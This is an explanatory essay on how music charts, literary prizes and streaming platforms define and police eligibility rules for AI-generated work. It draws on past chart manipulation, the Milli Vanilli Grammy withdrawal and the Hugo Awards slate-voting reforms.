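# How charts, awards and platforms write eligibility rules against AI-generated work

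## What an eligibility rule does and why AI-generated work is hard to exclude

An eligibility rule is a condition that a work must meet to enter a chart, compete for a prize or earn money on a platform, whatever its quality or popularity. Prize committees have long set word limits and closing dates, and chart compilers have long refused to count free copies. In 2025 and 2026, many of these bodies added conditions about generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, sound or video from a user's instructions. Over the same period, synthetic content, meaning anything made wholly or partly by such software, grew into a large share of what people submit. By July 2026, fully AI-generated tracks made up about half of new uploads to the French streaming service Deezer, according to Paste's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated*.

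Rule-writers usually distinguish AI-generated work, which AI made entirely or in its primary creative parts, from AI-assisted work, which people substantially made while AI supplied some expressive elements. For recordings, IFPI's *Music community introduces new labelling program to distinguish generative AI* (2026) reserves "AI-assisted" for tracks on which humans performed the lead vocal and the primary instruments. IFPI, the recording industry's international trade body, issued the document jointly with the Grammys, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and others. For its charts, the Australian Recording Industry Association (ARIA) defines a whole track as AI-generated if the lead vocal or a key instrumental part is AI-generated.

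### Charts, awards and platforms

A gatekeeper is a body that decides which works are counted, honoured, paid or hosted. Exclusion means something different in each case.

Music charts are meant to measure what people buy and play. The charts code of ARIA (2026) gives its charts' purpose as "to accurately report on music consumption in Australia", and Luminate's *About the Charts* likewise describes the American Billboard charts, for which Luminate supplies the data, as a measurement of consumption. This measurement already involves a good deal of judgement. ARIA weights shop sales to represent the national market and converts streams into equivalent sales, at one rate for paid services and another for services that carry advertising. If a fan buys four vinyl copies of the same album at once, ARIA counts one. But these conditions mostly concern whether a real customer in Australia paid for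 the recording or asked to hear it, while a condition about AI concerns the recording itself. Removing a song that thousands of people chose to play makes the chart a less complete account of what people played, so a compiler needs a reason other than accurate measurement to do it.

When IFPI (2026) announced worldwide chart principles for recordings made with AI, its chief executive, Victoria Oakley, said that charts "do more than just track sales; they celebrate human artistry and endeavour." ARIA (2026) announced its own rule a month later. Its chief executive, Annabelle Herd, said the charts would remain a "transparent measurement of the music Australia consumes", but that a chart that rewarded unlicensed AI output would undercut the music ARIA exists to represent. It is hard to see how a chart can fully measure what people consume and also celebrate human artistry.

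Award committees judge merit rather than keep a count. An award honours somebody for having done something, so how a work was made matters even when the work is excellent. Prize organisers also tend to leave questions of taste to the judges. When critics accused several winners of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI, the organisers' director-general, Razmi Farook, acknowledged in the Commonwealth Foundation's *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) a duty to respect the independent judges' choices. Organisers can, however, rule on eligibility without judging the stories again.

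Platforms host, recommend and pay for works, and they can stop doing one of these without stopping the others. Deezer still carries AI-generated tracks, but by October 2026 it had kept more than 42 million of them out of its recommendations, Wendel (2026) reported for the company in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. Deezer also planned a switch that would let users hide such tracks from their searches. A chart compiler's decision does not bind a platform. Barnett (2026) complained in *AI generated music. Banned from the charts, but still in your playlist* that streaming services in Australia still profit from tracks that ARIA has removed from its charts.

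One organisation may act in more than one of these roles. A recording that ARIA finds ineligible for its charts can also lose its gold or platinum accreditation, and it cannot win an ARIA Award.

### The six parts of a rule

Any eligibility rule has to settle six questions. Suppose a public library runs an annual short-story competition, the Harbour Prize, with a realistic rule on AI.

| Part | The Harbour Prize's rule |
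|---|---|
| What it covers | The wording of the submitted story. Plot ideas, research and the covering letter fall outside the rule. |
| Threshold | Entrants may use generative AI to correct spelling and grammar. A single sentence of AI composition makes the story ineligible. |
| Evidence accepted | A signed declaration from every entrant, and dated drafts and notes from the ten writers on the shortlist. |
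| Who decides | The library's prize manager and two writers who are not judging that year. |
| Sanction | Removal from the competition. A winner whom the panel finds ineligible after the award also returns the money. |
| Appeal | Within 28 days, to a solicitor with no tie to the library, who sees the same evidence. |

People argue most about the threshold, the amount or kind of AI use that makes a work ineligible, but the other parts of a rule can matter as much. The library's rule covers only wording, so an entrant who asks a chatbot for ten plots, picks one and writes every sentence unaided is eligible. If the rule also covered plots, that entrant would be ineligible, and the panel would need evidence of a conversation that left no trace in the text. An entrant who writes a story in Portuguese and has AI translate it is ineligible under the current rule, even though they invented the whole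 story. The library may not have meant to exclude such writers, and would not learn that it had until one of them appealed.

The music industry's labelling standard also leaves some AI-generated work uncovered. It applies to sound recordings but not to lyrics, composition, videos or cover art, so a band that sings and plays a song written entirely by a chatbot needs neither label.

Rules also differ in how they treat cases they don't mention. ARIA treats all recorded music on sale in Australia as eligible by default, subject to its code. Under Luminate's guidelines for Billboard, any promotional tactic, product category or other scenario that they don't mention is ineligible. A practice that nobody foresaw would therefore start out eligible for ARIA's charts but not for Billboard's.

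The last three parts determine how much an entrant can trust the process. In a dispute over ARIA's charts, the charts department's ruling goes to a committee of senior executives from ARIA's member companies, who normally have up to 48 hours to respond, and then to the association's board, whose decision is final. Anyone whose company has a stake in the dispute must stand aside. A weekly chart needs this speed, but an independent artist who contests an exclusion argues before executives of other record companies and has no appeal outside the association. Using a solicitor, as the Harbour Prize does, is slower and costs money. A prize can tolerate the delay more easily than a chart can, and it needs to be more careful because taking back an award amounts to a public accusation of dishonesty.

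### Manipulated demand and undisclosed origin

Chart compilers have long dealt with manipulation, which means artificially raising a work's count or votes, for example with bulk purchases, automated streams or organised ballots. Manipulation falsifies the demand that compilers measure, so it tends to show in figures they already have.

ARIA looks for chart manipulation by comparing reported sales and streams with a baseline of ordinary demand. Record companies and retailers must give at least five days' notice of any promotion likely to have a significant effect on sales, such as a signing session in a shop. Each week ARIA checks the sales and streaming files for unusual patterns at one retailer or a group of them, and compares these with the notices. If nobody can adequately explain a spike, ARIA removes the anomalous sales or, if it cannot separate them from the rest, discards that supplier's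 whole file for the week. ARIA can do this without a confession and without knowing who bought the records, and the recording can keep the rest of its count. A patient manipulator can still avoid detection by imitating ordinary demand.

The use of AI is a fact about how someone made a work, and the finished file may show no sign of it. A song's sales and streams may also all be genuine. If so, the chart has no irregular ones to subtract and must either keep the song or remove it entirely.

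Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Music Is Already Here* includes cases of two separate problems, false demand and AI origin. Owen Lyman-Schmidt of the folk group Makeshift Hammer found that another "artist" on Spotify had stolen the band's recordings, slightly changed their speed and gained thousands more streams than the originals, which he attributed to bots. People had made that music, but the demand for it was apparently false. With Velvet Sundown, which passed 1.4 million monthly listeners on Spotify in 2025, the problem was origin, because the band was fake and its songs, pictures and life stories were AI-generated. A cover of "Like a Prayer" that reached the upper part of the Australian charts in 2026 was harder to judge because its origin was in doubt. Experts thought its "highly compressed" audio suggested AI, but human producers compress audio too, and its 35 million Spotify streams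 were no evidence of whether the singer was human.

For written work, the writer may hold nearly all the evidence of how it was made. Sigrid Rausing (2026), the publisher of the literary magazine *Granta*, which had put the disputed Commonwealth stories on its website, wrote of the accusations that "we don't yet know, and perhaps we never will know". According to the Commonwealth Foundation's *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*, however, the organisers questioned all the regional winners about their creative process, examined working drafts, time-stamped documents and notes, consulted the judges and were satisfied that the writers had not used AI. The drafts and accounts came from the writers themselves, and the inquiry worked because they cooperated and had kept their papers. An equally honest writer who works in a single file and saves over each version could have much less evidence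 to show.

Gatekeepers have four main sources of evidence about a work's origin. A declaration is the submitter's statement of whether and how they used AI. A provenance record is information, attached to a file or kept by its maker, that shows how the work was made. A watermark is a signal that an AI tool embeds in its output so that software can recognise it later. A detector is software that estimates from the work itself whether AI produced it.

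The four depend on different people. Declarations and drafts come from the entrant, who has an interest in the result. A declaration can require a lot of detail. Amrap, a service that supplies Australian music to community radio, asks in its guidance *I’m using AI to create music. Am I allowed to upload it?* for the percentage of the music that AI generated, where in the music it was used, the date of creation, the programs used, and proof of payment for them. A musician who admits to using AI can supply all of this, but the form does little to catch one who denies it.

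Watermarks and signed metadata depend on the companies that build AI tools to add them. Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains that the European Commission's voluntary code of June 2026 commits signatories to mark their systems' output in layers that include digitally signed metadata. Metadata helps only while it stays attached to the file, so it is lost when a writer retypes a chatbot's paragraph. A detector doesn't need anyone's cooperation, but it can only estimate whether a work is AI-generated, whereas watermarks and metadata can, at best, provide a record of it.

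### Four aims that justify different rules

People often support the same restriction on AI work for different reasons. They have at least four aims between them, and each aim calls for a different test.

One aim is to protect human livelihoods. In a poll that Ipsos ran for Deezer, 69% of 9,000 people in eight countries saw fully AI-generated music as a threat to artists' livelihoods (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). This aim calls for a test of how much of the work people did. It is the only one of the four aims that gives a reason to exclude a clearly labelled song that a fully licensed service generated from a prompt and that real listeners enjoy. It also bears more directly on payment than on rank, since a song removed from a chart can still compete with musicians for royalties. Oakley's wish to celebrate human artistry leads to a similar test, though honouring musicians is different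 from keeping them in work.

Another aim is to inform audiences honestly, which requires a label, and exclusion only when somebody conceals the work's origin. The same poll found 80% in favour of labelling both AI-generated and AI-assisted music, while 60% of streaming users wanted fully AI-generated tracks kept out of major charts alongside human-made ones. Listeners seem to need labels, since 74% of streaming users believed their playlists held no fully AI-generated music, yet nearly 57% of the roughly 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026 arrived with at least one such track. The comparison is loose because the two groups are different people and the second figure relies on Deezer's own detection, but better sampling is unlikely to close a gap that large.

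The aim of protecting copyright in training data, the recordings or texts from which an AI system learned, leads to rules about which tools artists may use. A singer who records every vocal and guitar part, then adds AI strings from an unlicensed generator and says so, would satisfy the first two aims but fail this one. Complete Music Update's *Record labels come together to propose rules* (2026) explains that such a rule would be hard to apply because artists would have to list every tool they used, and the industry would need a clearer guide to the small minority of tools that are currently licensed. Herd's defence of the Australian rule relies on this aim, but ARIA's code tests whether AI generated "the entirety or the primary portion" of the creative elements, so it excludes a wholly generated track even if the service that produced it was licensed.

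The remaining aim is to stop fraud and floods of submissions, which a gatekeeper may be able to do without asking about AI. The Harbour Prize could limit each person to one story. A platform can withhold royalties from false plays, whoever or whatever made the music. AI matters to this aim because it makes large numbers of songs or stories easy to produce. According to Deezer's own figures, reported in PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*, AI-generated songs account for only 1–3% of all plays on the service, but as many as 85% of those plays may have been fraudulent in 2025. A few heavy users of bots could account for many of the fraudulent plays, so the figure does not show that most people who release AI music are cheating.

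A rule can serve several of these aims at once. The IFPI principles, for example, combine requirements for human authorship, lawful tools, labelling and streaming figures free of manipulation. This gives a chart compiler more grounds for exclusion, but it can also make it harder to tell which ground was used. ARIA keeps disputes and its decisions on them confidential unless it authorises disclosure, so the public may learn that a song was excluded but not whether the objection was to the singer, the software or the streaming figures.

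## What earlier chart manipulation taught rule-writers

Chart compilers wrote many of their current rules after promoters found cheap ways to push records up the rankings. Each time, promoters turned to whatever the new rule left open. The same rulebooks now include rules on AI. ARIA's code lists artificial inflation of streams next to recordings that "are not substantially human created" as things that can undermine the integrity of its charts. But the older rules mostly test whether demand for a record is genuine, so they are only partly useful for judging how someone made it.

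### Payola and the duty to disclose

Payola is secret payment to a broadcaster for playing a record. It worked because listeners took airplay as a sign that a disc jockey liked a record or that the public was buying it, and because airplay led to sales and chart positions. In *Payola in Radio and Television Broadcasting* (1979), the economist Ronald Coase traced the practice to the late nineteenth century, when music publishers paid stage performers to sing their songs. American publishers founded an association in 1917 to stop the payments, but the payments continued because any one publisher could gain by breaking the agreement.

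In 1959 a US House subcommittee that had been investigating rigged television quiz shows turned to radio. At its hearings in 1960, disc jockeys admitted taking money from record companies, and Congress amended the Communications Act the same year. Under the amended law, a record company can pay for airplay, but whoever pays or accepts the money must tell the station, and the station must tell its listeners. Anyone who hides a payment can be fined $10,000 and imprisoned for a year.

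Record companies later paid independent promoters to deal with the stations for them. In 2005 Sony BMG paid $10 million to settle an investigation by New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, who had obtained internal emails about gifts and trips for radio programmers. The duty to disclose was easiest to enforce when an official could compel companies to hand over their correspondence, which no chart compiler can do.

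Coase doubted that the law was wise. He treated payola as a price for scarce airtime and argued that companies forbidden to pay it would spend the money on other kinds of promotion, possibly to less effect. He also noted that the complaints had come from established publishers, who were losing ground to rock and roll from small labels, and that payment was one way for a small label to get on the air. His defence of payola works less well for a chart, which has no airtime to sell and is useless if its places are for sale. His question about who gains from a rule still applies when an industry body excludes AI-generated songs that compete with its members' recordings.

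### From shop reports to sales data

British chart compilers once relied on a sample of record shops whose staff wrote each sale in a diary. Anyone who learned which shops were in the sample could buy copies of a record there or persuade an assistant to write in false sales, which the trade called hyping. Gallup, the polling company that took over the chart in 1983, replaced the diaries with electronic terminals. Inventing a sale became harder, but a record company could still send people to buy its records or give free stock to a helpful shop.

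The Official Charts Company, which now compiles the UK charts, still forbids these methods. Its *Rules for Chart Eligibility* (2020), which covers singles, bans interference with the machines that record sales, free records by one artist as a reward for promoting another, and payments to a shop that depend on a record's chart position. If the company has reason to believe that any of this has happened, it can remove the irregular transactions or exclude the record at once. If it excludes a record, it must tell the record company, the distributor and the trade bodies in writing on the next working day. If it only removes transactions, it need only tell the trade bodies.

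In the United States, Billboard ranked albums using shops' own reports of their best sellers. These reports listed records in order without sales figures, and a manager could move a record up the list as a favour, in return for free copies, or because it was the kind of music the shop's staff noticed. On 25 May 1991, Billboard switched its album chart to SoundScan, which collected sales data from shops' barcode scanners.

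The rankings changed at once, and country, rap and heavy metal did much better than before. The rap group N.W.A. reached number one in June, and in September Garth Brooks's *Ropin' the Wind* became the first country album to enter the chart at the top. Only six albums of any kind had done that before SoundScan. Number-one debuts soon became common, because a popular album tends to sell most in its first week and the old reports had been too slow and vague to show it. Shop staff may have underrated music they didn't follow, so bribery need not explain much of the earlier error.

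The sociologists N. Anand and Richard Peterson used this episode in *When Market Information Constitutes Fields* (2000) to argue that charts help to form the industry they describe. Record companies, shops and broadcasters all treat the same chart as the state of the market and base their decisions on it. When the method changed, their idea of what the public wanted changed too, even though public tastes had not suddenly shifted. A rule that removes AI-generated songs from a chart would have a similar effect, because a label or radio station that relies on the chart would underestimate how much people play this music.

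Scanned sales still count towards the American album charts, and streams now do too. Luminate, SoundScan's successor, holds US album sales data going back to 1991, according to its *Methodology FAQs*. Billboard says its retail sample covers more than 90% of the market.

### Bulk orders and the bestseller dagger

A barcode scan shows that somebody bought a copy, but not why. Book buyers had already exploited this. *The Discipline of Market Leaders*, a management book, spent 15 weeks on The New York Times bestseller list. In 1995 *BusinessWeek* reported that its authors and the consulting firm behind them had organised purchases of thousands of copies through bookshops around the country.

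The Times prints a dagger beside a title when some shops report bulk orders for it. The book keeps its place, and readers can decide how much the rank means. This is fairer than excluding the book when a company honestly buys 500 copies for its staff, but it depends on shops noticing and reporting the orders. In 2017 the novel *Handbook for Mortals* reached the top of the young adult list after callers asked shops whether they reported to the Times and then placed large orders. Booksellers said the callers kept the orders below the size that would attract attention. Other writers compared these accounts in public, and the Times removed the book within a day.

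Music charts tend to leave repeat purchases by the same customer out of the count instead of marking the title. ARIA requires download shops to report how many different customers bought a recording, and it uses that figure. p1source's *Billboard Guide*, written for fans who want to lift an act up the American charts, says that only one digital copy per customer counts.

Record companies can weaken such limits by selling many versions of one album. ARIA counts several copies bought together as one sale only if they are identical, and it does not limit how many eligible versions can count towards an album's total. A fan who buys four different editions therefore appears to count four times. Billboard restricted this practice in February 2025, but only for downloads sold exclusively through artists' and labels' own web shops. American Songwriter (2025) reported a limit of four such versions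 over an album's lifetime and minimum prices of $7.99 for a CD and $15.99 for a vinyl record.

### Albums sold with tickets and T-shirts

Once first-week sales decided an album's peak position, musicians had good reason to sell the album with something that fans wanted more. The price of a concert ticket or T-shirt could include an album, often with no separate price visible to the buyer. According to Pollack Media's *Billboard Announces New Chart Rules*, a repost of Billboard's 2020 announcement, artists also sold vinyl records with an instant download, weeks or months before they manufactured and shipped the records. The download counted towards the current week's chart, so an artist slightly behind a rival could announce a new vinyl edition and gain sales before it was pressed.

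Billboard tightened its rules in January 2020, but Gupta Media (2020), a marketing agency, thought this had done little because artists "quickly found workarounds". Under a stricter rule that followed later that year, people who bought tickets or merchandise would have to choose to add the album, and physical copies would count only when the seller shipped them (Official Charts Company, *Billboard announces new chart rules*, 2020).

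Three years later Billboard began counting some bundles again, under the name "fan packs". According to Complete Music Update's *Billboard updates chart rules on bundles yet again* (2023), Billboard cited research showing that fans want to support an artist by buying several things at once. The near-ban had excluded genuine purchases as well as those that didn't reflect demand for the music.

Other compilers use price to separate demand for an album from demand for the ticket or merchandise sold with it. ARIA counts an album sold with a concert ticket only if the buyer could get the ticket alone for less. In its code's example, a $60 package of ticket and album qualifies when the ticket alone costs $50. If fans can get the ticket only with the album, none of the albums count, whatever the price. The Official Charts Company's *Rules for Chart Eligibility* (2023), its rulebook for albums, sets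 minimum wholesale prices for boxed packages. A box with a badge or wristband must cost at least 20% more than the standard album, and a box with a T-shirt at least 80% more.

These tests treat an extra payment or a separate click as evidence that the buyer chose the music. The British rulebook also requires evidence before the sale. A label must notify the company two full working days before a promotion begins and send images of every page on which it will appear. Sales made before approval may not count.

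### Fans, bots and repeated plays

Billboard added on-demand streams to its album chart in November 2014, according to Stereogum. A stream costs a subscriber nothing extra, so one determined fan can produce thousands of them, and a bot can produce more. Chart compilers responded by restricting which plays count. For YouTube, Luminate accepts only plays of at least 30 seconds from logged-in accounts, and it counts a recording in a country only on days when it gets at least 100 plays there. It also caps how many of one user's plays of a recording can count each day. Luminate does not publish the cap, which makes sense, because fans who knew it could stop at the limit and switch to another account.

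ARIA counts a play only if the listener asked for the recording. A song that a service just suggests does not count, but any song in a playlist counts if the listener started the playlist and heard enough of the song. The British rules let fans save an album before release but exclude any plays the service then starts automatically.

Bots can also inflate sales in web shops. Under the rules described by American Songwriter, buyers of digital albums from an artist's own shop must redeem the download and pass a test meant to stop automated purchases. A shop that submits illegitimate data three times within a year can lose the right to report sales for at least 90 days. If its shipments of physical albums depart from normal sales trends, it must supply more detail, including buyers' locations and whether they used software to disguise those locations. ARIA is stricter about which shops may report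 sales, and requires any shop run by an artist, label or fan club to prove its independence or submit to regular outside audits.

Organised fans, unlike bots, can follow every rule and still change the result. The p1source guide tells readers that paid streams count more than free ones and suggests starting a free trial of a premium account. Another fan site, billboardskz (2026), explains that this works because Billboard puts plays from trial accounts in the higher tier. The guide's readers are real people who like the music, and it is hard to say when their enthusiasm becomes manipulation. Compilers have mostly avoided the question by limiting how much any one person can add to a chart total. Block voting for awards raises a similar problem, since every voter may be a real member.

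Some British chart rules reduce the weight of streams that nobody disputes are genuine. In March 2017 all 16 songs on Ed Sheeran's album *÷* entered the top 20 of the singles chart, mostly through ordinary streaming. The Official Charts Company then limited each lead artist to three songs and made streams count for less when a song was in long decline. Under the 2020 rules, 100 paid or 600 free streams equal one download. From a song's tenth week in the chart, those numbers double to 200 and 1,200 if it has declined for three consecutive weeks. Music Week found that the changes had helped more songs reach the upper part of the chart.

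The British album chart also reduces the influence of hit singles. It cuts the streams of an album's two most popular songs to the average of the next 14, adds up the 16 songs and counts every 1,000 streams as one sale. If two hits have 2 million streams each and the next 14 songs average 50,000, the album has 4.7 million streams, but the chart counts 800,000, which is 800 sales instead of 4,700. ARIA makes a similar adjustment with an album's ten most popular songs. Both compilers adjust the count because they think a hit single should not take an album to the top of the chart by itself, not because they are accusing anyone of cheating.

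### How a cap and a weight change a total

Luminate weights streams, purchases and airplay differently because it considers them "unequal measures of listener engagement and economic value" (*Equivalent weighting*). For 2026, it counts 1,000 paid or 2,500 ad-supported streams as one album (Luminate, 2026).

Suppose two groups of people play the same song in one week. The first is 40,000 casual listeners with free accounts, who each play it five times. The second is 500 fans with paid accounts, who each play it 100 times a day. The real cap is secret, so assume it is ten plays per person per day.

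| Group | Plays in the week | Album units without a cap | Album units with the cap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 40,000 casual listeners, free accounts | 200,000 | 80 | 80 |
| 500 fans, paid accounts | 350,000 | 350 | 35 |
| Total | 550,000 | 430 | 115 |

Without the cap, 500 people contribute more than four times as much to the total as 40,000 casual listeners, who account for most of it once the cap applies. The cap removes 315,000 plays from the calculation without anyone having to decide whether they came from fans or bots.

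Counting a free stream as 40% of a paid one has the opposite effect. If both counted equally, the casual listeners would contribute 200 units rather than 80. The fans' 35 units would fall to 14 if they used free accounts, but would return to 35 if they used a free trial.

The cap applies to accounts, so its effectiveness depends on how well account holders' identities are checked. If the 500 fans each ran ten paid accounts and played the song ten times a day on every one, they would produce 350,000 eligible plays and get all 350 units back. Luminate and YouTube therefore also look for fraud and can disqualify plays that stay under the cap.

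If it turned out that AI had generated the song, every figure in the table would stay the same.

### YouTube's withdrawal from Billboard

The weights have caused one of the larger disputes of recent years, though neither side was accused of cheating. Until 2018, Billboard counted 1,500 on-demand streams of any kind as one album unit, according to its announcement of the change. It then set the rates at 1,250 paid streams or 3,750 free ones. Jimmy Iovine of Apple, whose music service has no free tier, had argued the year before that "people who pay for subscriptions should be advantaged".

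On 16 December 2025 Billboard announced the rates of 1,000 and 2,500, which narrowed the gap between paid and free streams. YouTube, much of whose audience listens free, said the next day that it would withdraw its data from the American charts. Music Business Worldwide's *Billboard just made 'free' streams worth more on its US charts* (2025) quoted YouTube's head of music, Lyor Cohen, saying that "every play should count equally". Billboard excluded YouTube plays from its charts throughout 2026, although Luminate still received them for its own database. Hypebot, a music trade site, advised marketers to put more effort into paid services.

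In November 2026 Billboard lowered the free rate again, to 1,500 streams, starting in the first week of January 2027, and YouTube agreed to return. The casual listeners in the example above would then contribute about 133 units instead of 80. Houghton (2026) reports in *Free Streams Count More on Billboard Charts,YouTube Returns* that Billboard attributed the change to an annual review of digital revenue. The new rate is a compromise between Billboard's old formula and the equal count that YouTube had demanded.

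Chart weights already favour some kinds of listening because they earn more money, so a compiler cannot object to an AI rule merely because it departs from a plain count. Compilers also depend on companies that can stop supplying data. Billboard lost YouTube's plays for a year in a dispute over a formula, and a chart that relied on a streaming service to identify AI-generated tracks would face similar pressure.

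### Which tools carry over to AI-generated work

Caps, minimum prices, shipping rules and limits on bulk purchases cannot identify an AI-generated song, because one with real listeners can meet them all. They still work against people who use bots to collect royalties on AI tracks. A limit on songs per artist could help against floods of uploads, but an uploader can get around it by releasing the songs under many invented artist names.

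Weights look more promising. Instead of fully including or removing an AI-generated song, a chart compiler could count its plays at half the usual rate. But the compiler would need to know which songs were AI-generated. A streaming service can tell from its billing records which accounts pay for a subscription, but a compiler has no comparable record of who used AI.

The payola law is the closest precedent, because it dealt with a hidden fact about why a record was on the air. It suggests that a duty to declare AI use needs a penalty for concealment and someone able to investigate. The Times's dagger is a precedent for labels, which let a gatekeeper inform the public without deciding whether a work deserves its place. But the dagger relies on reports from booksellers, who have little reason to hide a bulk order, whereas a musician may lose a chart position by admitting to AI use.

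Rules that make suppliers responsible for what they submit also carry over to AI-generated music. Billboard's rule of suspending shops after three bad reports could be adapted to suspend distributors that repeatedly deliver undeclared AI tracks. The threshold might need to change, since a distributor that handles a million songs could quickly make three honest mistakes. Advance approval, which the British company requires for bundles, would suit musicians who are unsure whether a particular use of AI is acceptable. ARIA already lets record companies ask for a ruling when a recording's eligibility is in doubt.

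ARIA's code also allows it to ask a record company for any information relevant to a recording's eligibility, and to exclude the recording if the company doesn't help. It could therefore request studio files from a singer's label without first proving that the singer is synthetic. ARIA decides suspected breaches of the code on the balance of probability, meaning that a breach must be more likely than not. When sales spike oddly, it has sales figures as evidence. But if the main evidence is that a voice sounds artificial, ARIA could remove a human singer after finding little more than an even chance of a breach.

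## How awards handled false credits, organised voting and new tools

An award honours people for their work, so its organisers need to know who did it. The Grammys dealt with uncredited singers in 1990, and the same questions arise when a voice may be synthetic. Award organisers have also faced organised voting, administrators who misused eligibility rules, and machines that seemed to do an artist's work.

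### Milli Vanilli's Grammy

Milli Vanilli, the pop duo of Rob Pilatus and Fab Morvan, won the Grammy for best new artist in February 1990. Their American debut album, *Girl You Know It's True*, sold about seven million copies, but neither man had sung on it. Their German producer, Frank Farian, had recorded other singers and hired Pilatus and Morvan to dance and mime.

Grammy voters had little chance of noticing a false credit. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Milli Vanilli to Forfeit Best New Artist Grammy*, about 6,000 members of the recording academy chose the winners from a field that could start with 10,000 entries, and they relied on the album credits that record companies supplied. Those companies had a financial interest in voters believing the credits.

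One warning came at a show in Connecticut in July 1989, when the recorded vocal stuck and repeated one phrase until Pilatus ran off the stage, as he later told the Los Angeles Times (1990). Another came that December, when Charles Shaw, one of the real singers, told a New York newspaper what had happened. He then took it back, reportedly in return for $150,000 from Farian. The duo won two months later. When the academy's president, Michael Greene, heard the rumours in the autumn of 1990, he telephoned the duo's American label, Arista, which told him the rumours were malicious.

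Farian confessed in November 1990 after a quarrel with Pilatus and Morvan. The Los Angeles Times' *Milli Vanilli Is Really a Marcel Marceau Act* (1990) reported that they wanted to sing on the next album and he didn't want to use their voices. Farian and Arista both said the label had not known about the false credit, but Pilatus said its president, Clive Davis, had known. If Farian was right, Arista supplied the credit in good faith, which can happen whenever a label accepts a finished recording from an outside producer. A rule that punishes only deliberate lies would not apply to a label in that position.

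The academy's trustees withdrew the award within a week. They gave one reason, that the label credit on the album "was incorrect", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Grammy Award Stripped From Milli Vanilli*. Greene accepted that companies assemble and package groups, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Pact With the Devil’*. He objected that the album credited the vocals to "Rob and Fab", so members had voted on false information. The academy did not say whether the two dancers could have won the same prize with an album that named the real singers.

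The duo was also already on the ballot for the next Grammys. The academy refused to count votes for them in the album, record and pop performance categories, but it kept "Blame It on the Rain" in the contest for best song because that award would go to the songwriter, Diane Warren. Greene explained that members in that category vote "for the song, not the performer", according to a Los Angeles Times report from December 1990 that a blog reposted as *Milli Vanilli’s “Blame It on the Rain” will remain eligible* (2020).

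Pilatus and Morvan wanted the withdrawn award to go to the real singers, but Greene refused. The trustees left it vacant rather than give it to the runner-up, because voters might have split differently among the other four nominees if Milli Vanilli had not been on the ballot. Rerunning an election with thousands of voters is harder than asking a small jury to meet again.

An essay carried by the broadcaster KPBS (2025) argues that the affair is one reason new acts must now prove their authenticity before Grammy voters will accept them. The claim is hard to test, but it suggests that a single deception can make things harder for honest newcomers.

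At least six people knew who had sung on Milli Vanilli's album, and one of them had told a reporter before the Grammy vote was announced. Someone who generates a vocal alone at home has no paid singers or partners who might fall out with them and reveal it. An award that relies on insiders to expose false credits is therefore less likely to catch a synthetic singer than it was to catch Milli Vanilli.

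### The Hugo slates of 2013 to 2015

Members of the annual World Science Fiction Convention, or Worldcon, choose the winners of the Hugo Awards, science fiction's best-known prizes. Until 2016 each member could nominate up to five works in a category, and the five works with the most nominations became finalists. Members then ranked the finalists in a second vote, with "No Award" as an option.

*A Proportional Voting System for Awards Nominations Resistant to Voting Blocs* (Quinn and Schneier, 2016) describes how a minority of voters took over the nomination stage of the Hugo Awards. In 2013 the novelist Larry Correia urged his blog's readers to register and vote. In 2014 his campaign, the Sad Puppies, published a slate, a list of works for followers to nominate together. In 2015 there were two overlapping slates, one from the Sad Puppies, now led by Brad Torgersen, and one from Theodore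 Beale's Rabid Puppies. Torgersen argued that Hugo voters passed over popular books in favour of literary or politically progressive ones. Works on the slates initially took all five places in seven of 17 categories.

These were real, dues-paying members who had broken no rule. They succeeded because everyone else's nominations were scattered. Quinn and Schneier give the example of 800 people who nominate three works each from a field of 20. Each work might get between 80 and 160 nominations. If another 200 people all nominate the same five works, those five get 200 nominations each and fill the ballot, although only a fifth of the voters wanted them.

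Other members voted against the slates in the final vote. No Award won in five categories, as many times as in the previous half-century, so nobody received a prize in those categories. The only winner from the slates was the film *Guardians of the Galaxy*, which had enough support to reach the ballot without them. But No Award could not restore the stories that the slates had pushed off the ballot.

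### Counting nominations to weaken a bloc

Jameson Quinn, a statistician, and Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, worked with science fiction fans on a new way to count nominations, which the fans named E Pluribus Hugo. It works in four steps:

1. Each voter nominates up to five works, without ranking them.
2. Each ballot is worth one point, which the administrators divide equally among the works on it that are still in the running.
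3. The administrators take the two works with the fewest points and eliminate whichever of them has fewer nominations.
4. They divide the points again and repeat the process until only the finalists remain.

Suppose 40 people nominate works for an award with three finalists. Twelve follow a slate and nominate A, B and C. Two others nominate only A, and one nominates only B. Of the remaining 25, six nominate only D, five nominate only E, five nominate both D and E, and nine nominate only F.

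| Work | Nominations | Points in round 1 | Points in round 2 | Points in round 3 | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| A (slate) | 14 | 6 | 8 | 8 | Finalist |
| B (slate) | 13 | 5 | 7 | 7 | Out in round 3 |
| C (slate) | 12 | 4 | – | – | Out in round 1 |
| D | 11 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 11 | Finalist |
| E | 10 | 7.5 | 7.5 | – | Out in round 2 |
| F | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | Finalist |

If the award took the three works with the most nominations, a slate backed by 30% of the voters would fill every place. Under the new count, B and C have the fewest points in the first round, and C is eliminated because fewer people nominated it. Each slate ballot then gives half a point each to A and B, instead of a third of a point to each of three works. In the second round, B and E have the fewest points, and E is eliminated because B has more nominations. In the third round, B loses to A, leaving the slate with one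 of the three finalists.

F reaches the final with fewer nominations than E because its supporters nominated nothing else, which gave it a full nine points and kept it out of the bottom two. Quinn and Schneier argue that nominating only one work rarely gives it such an advantage in a real Hugo vote. A voter's less popular choices tend to drop out early, so the favourite ends up with the whole point anyway. Leaving other works off a ballot also cannot add to the favourite's nominations, which decide each elimination. Hugo data examined in *Approval-Based Shortlisting* (2020) also suggest that the voting method rarely promotes an unpopular work, since the six finalists always came from the seven works with the most nominations.

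The method is less powerful than the example may suggest. Quinn and Schneier recounted the 2015 nominations and found that the method would have taken one place from the slates in six categories and two places in another two. They also added an imaginary bloc to the 2014 ballots, whose members all nominated the same five works. To take all five places reliably, the bloc needed 19% of voters under the old count and 54% under the new one. To take three places, it needed 10.5% under the old count and 26% under the new one. Schneier told readers of File 770, a science fiction news site, that the method "cannot save the Hugos from slate voting", because it removes only about one slate finalist per category. More independent members also had to vote.

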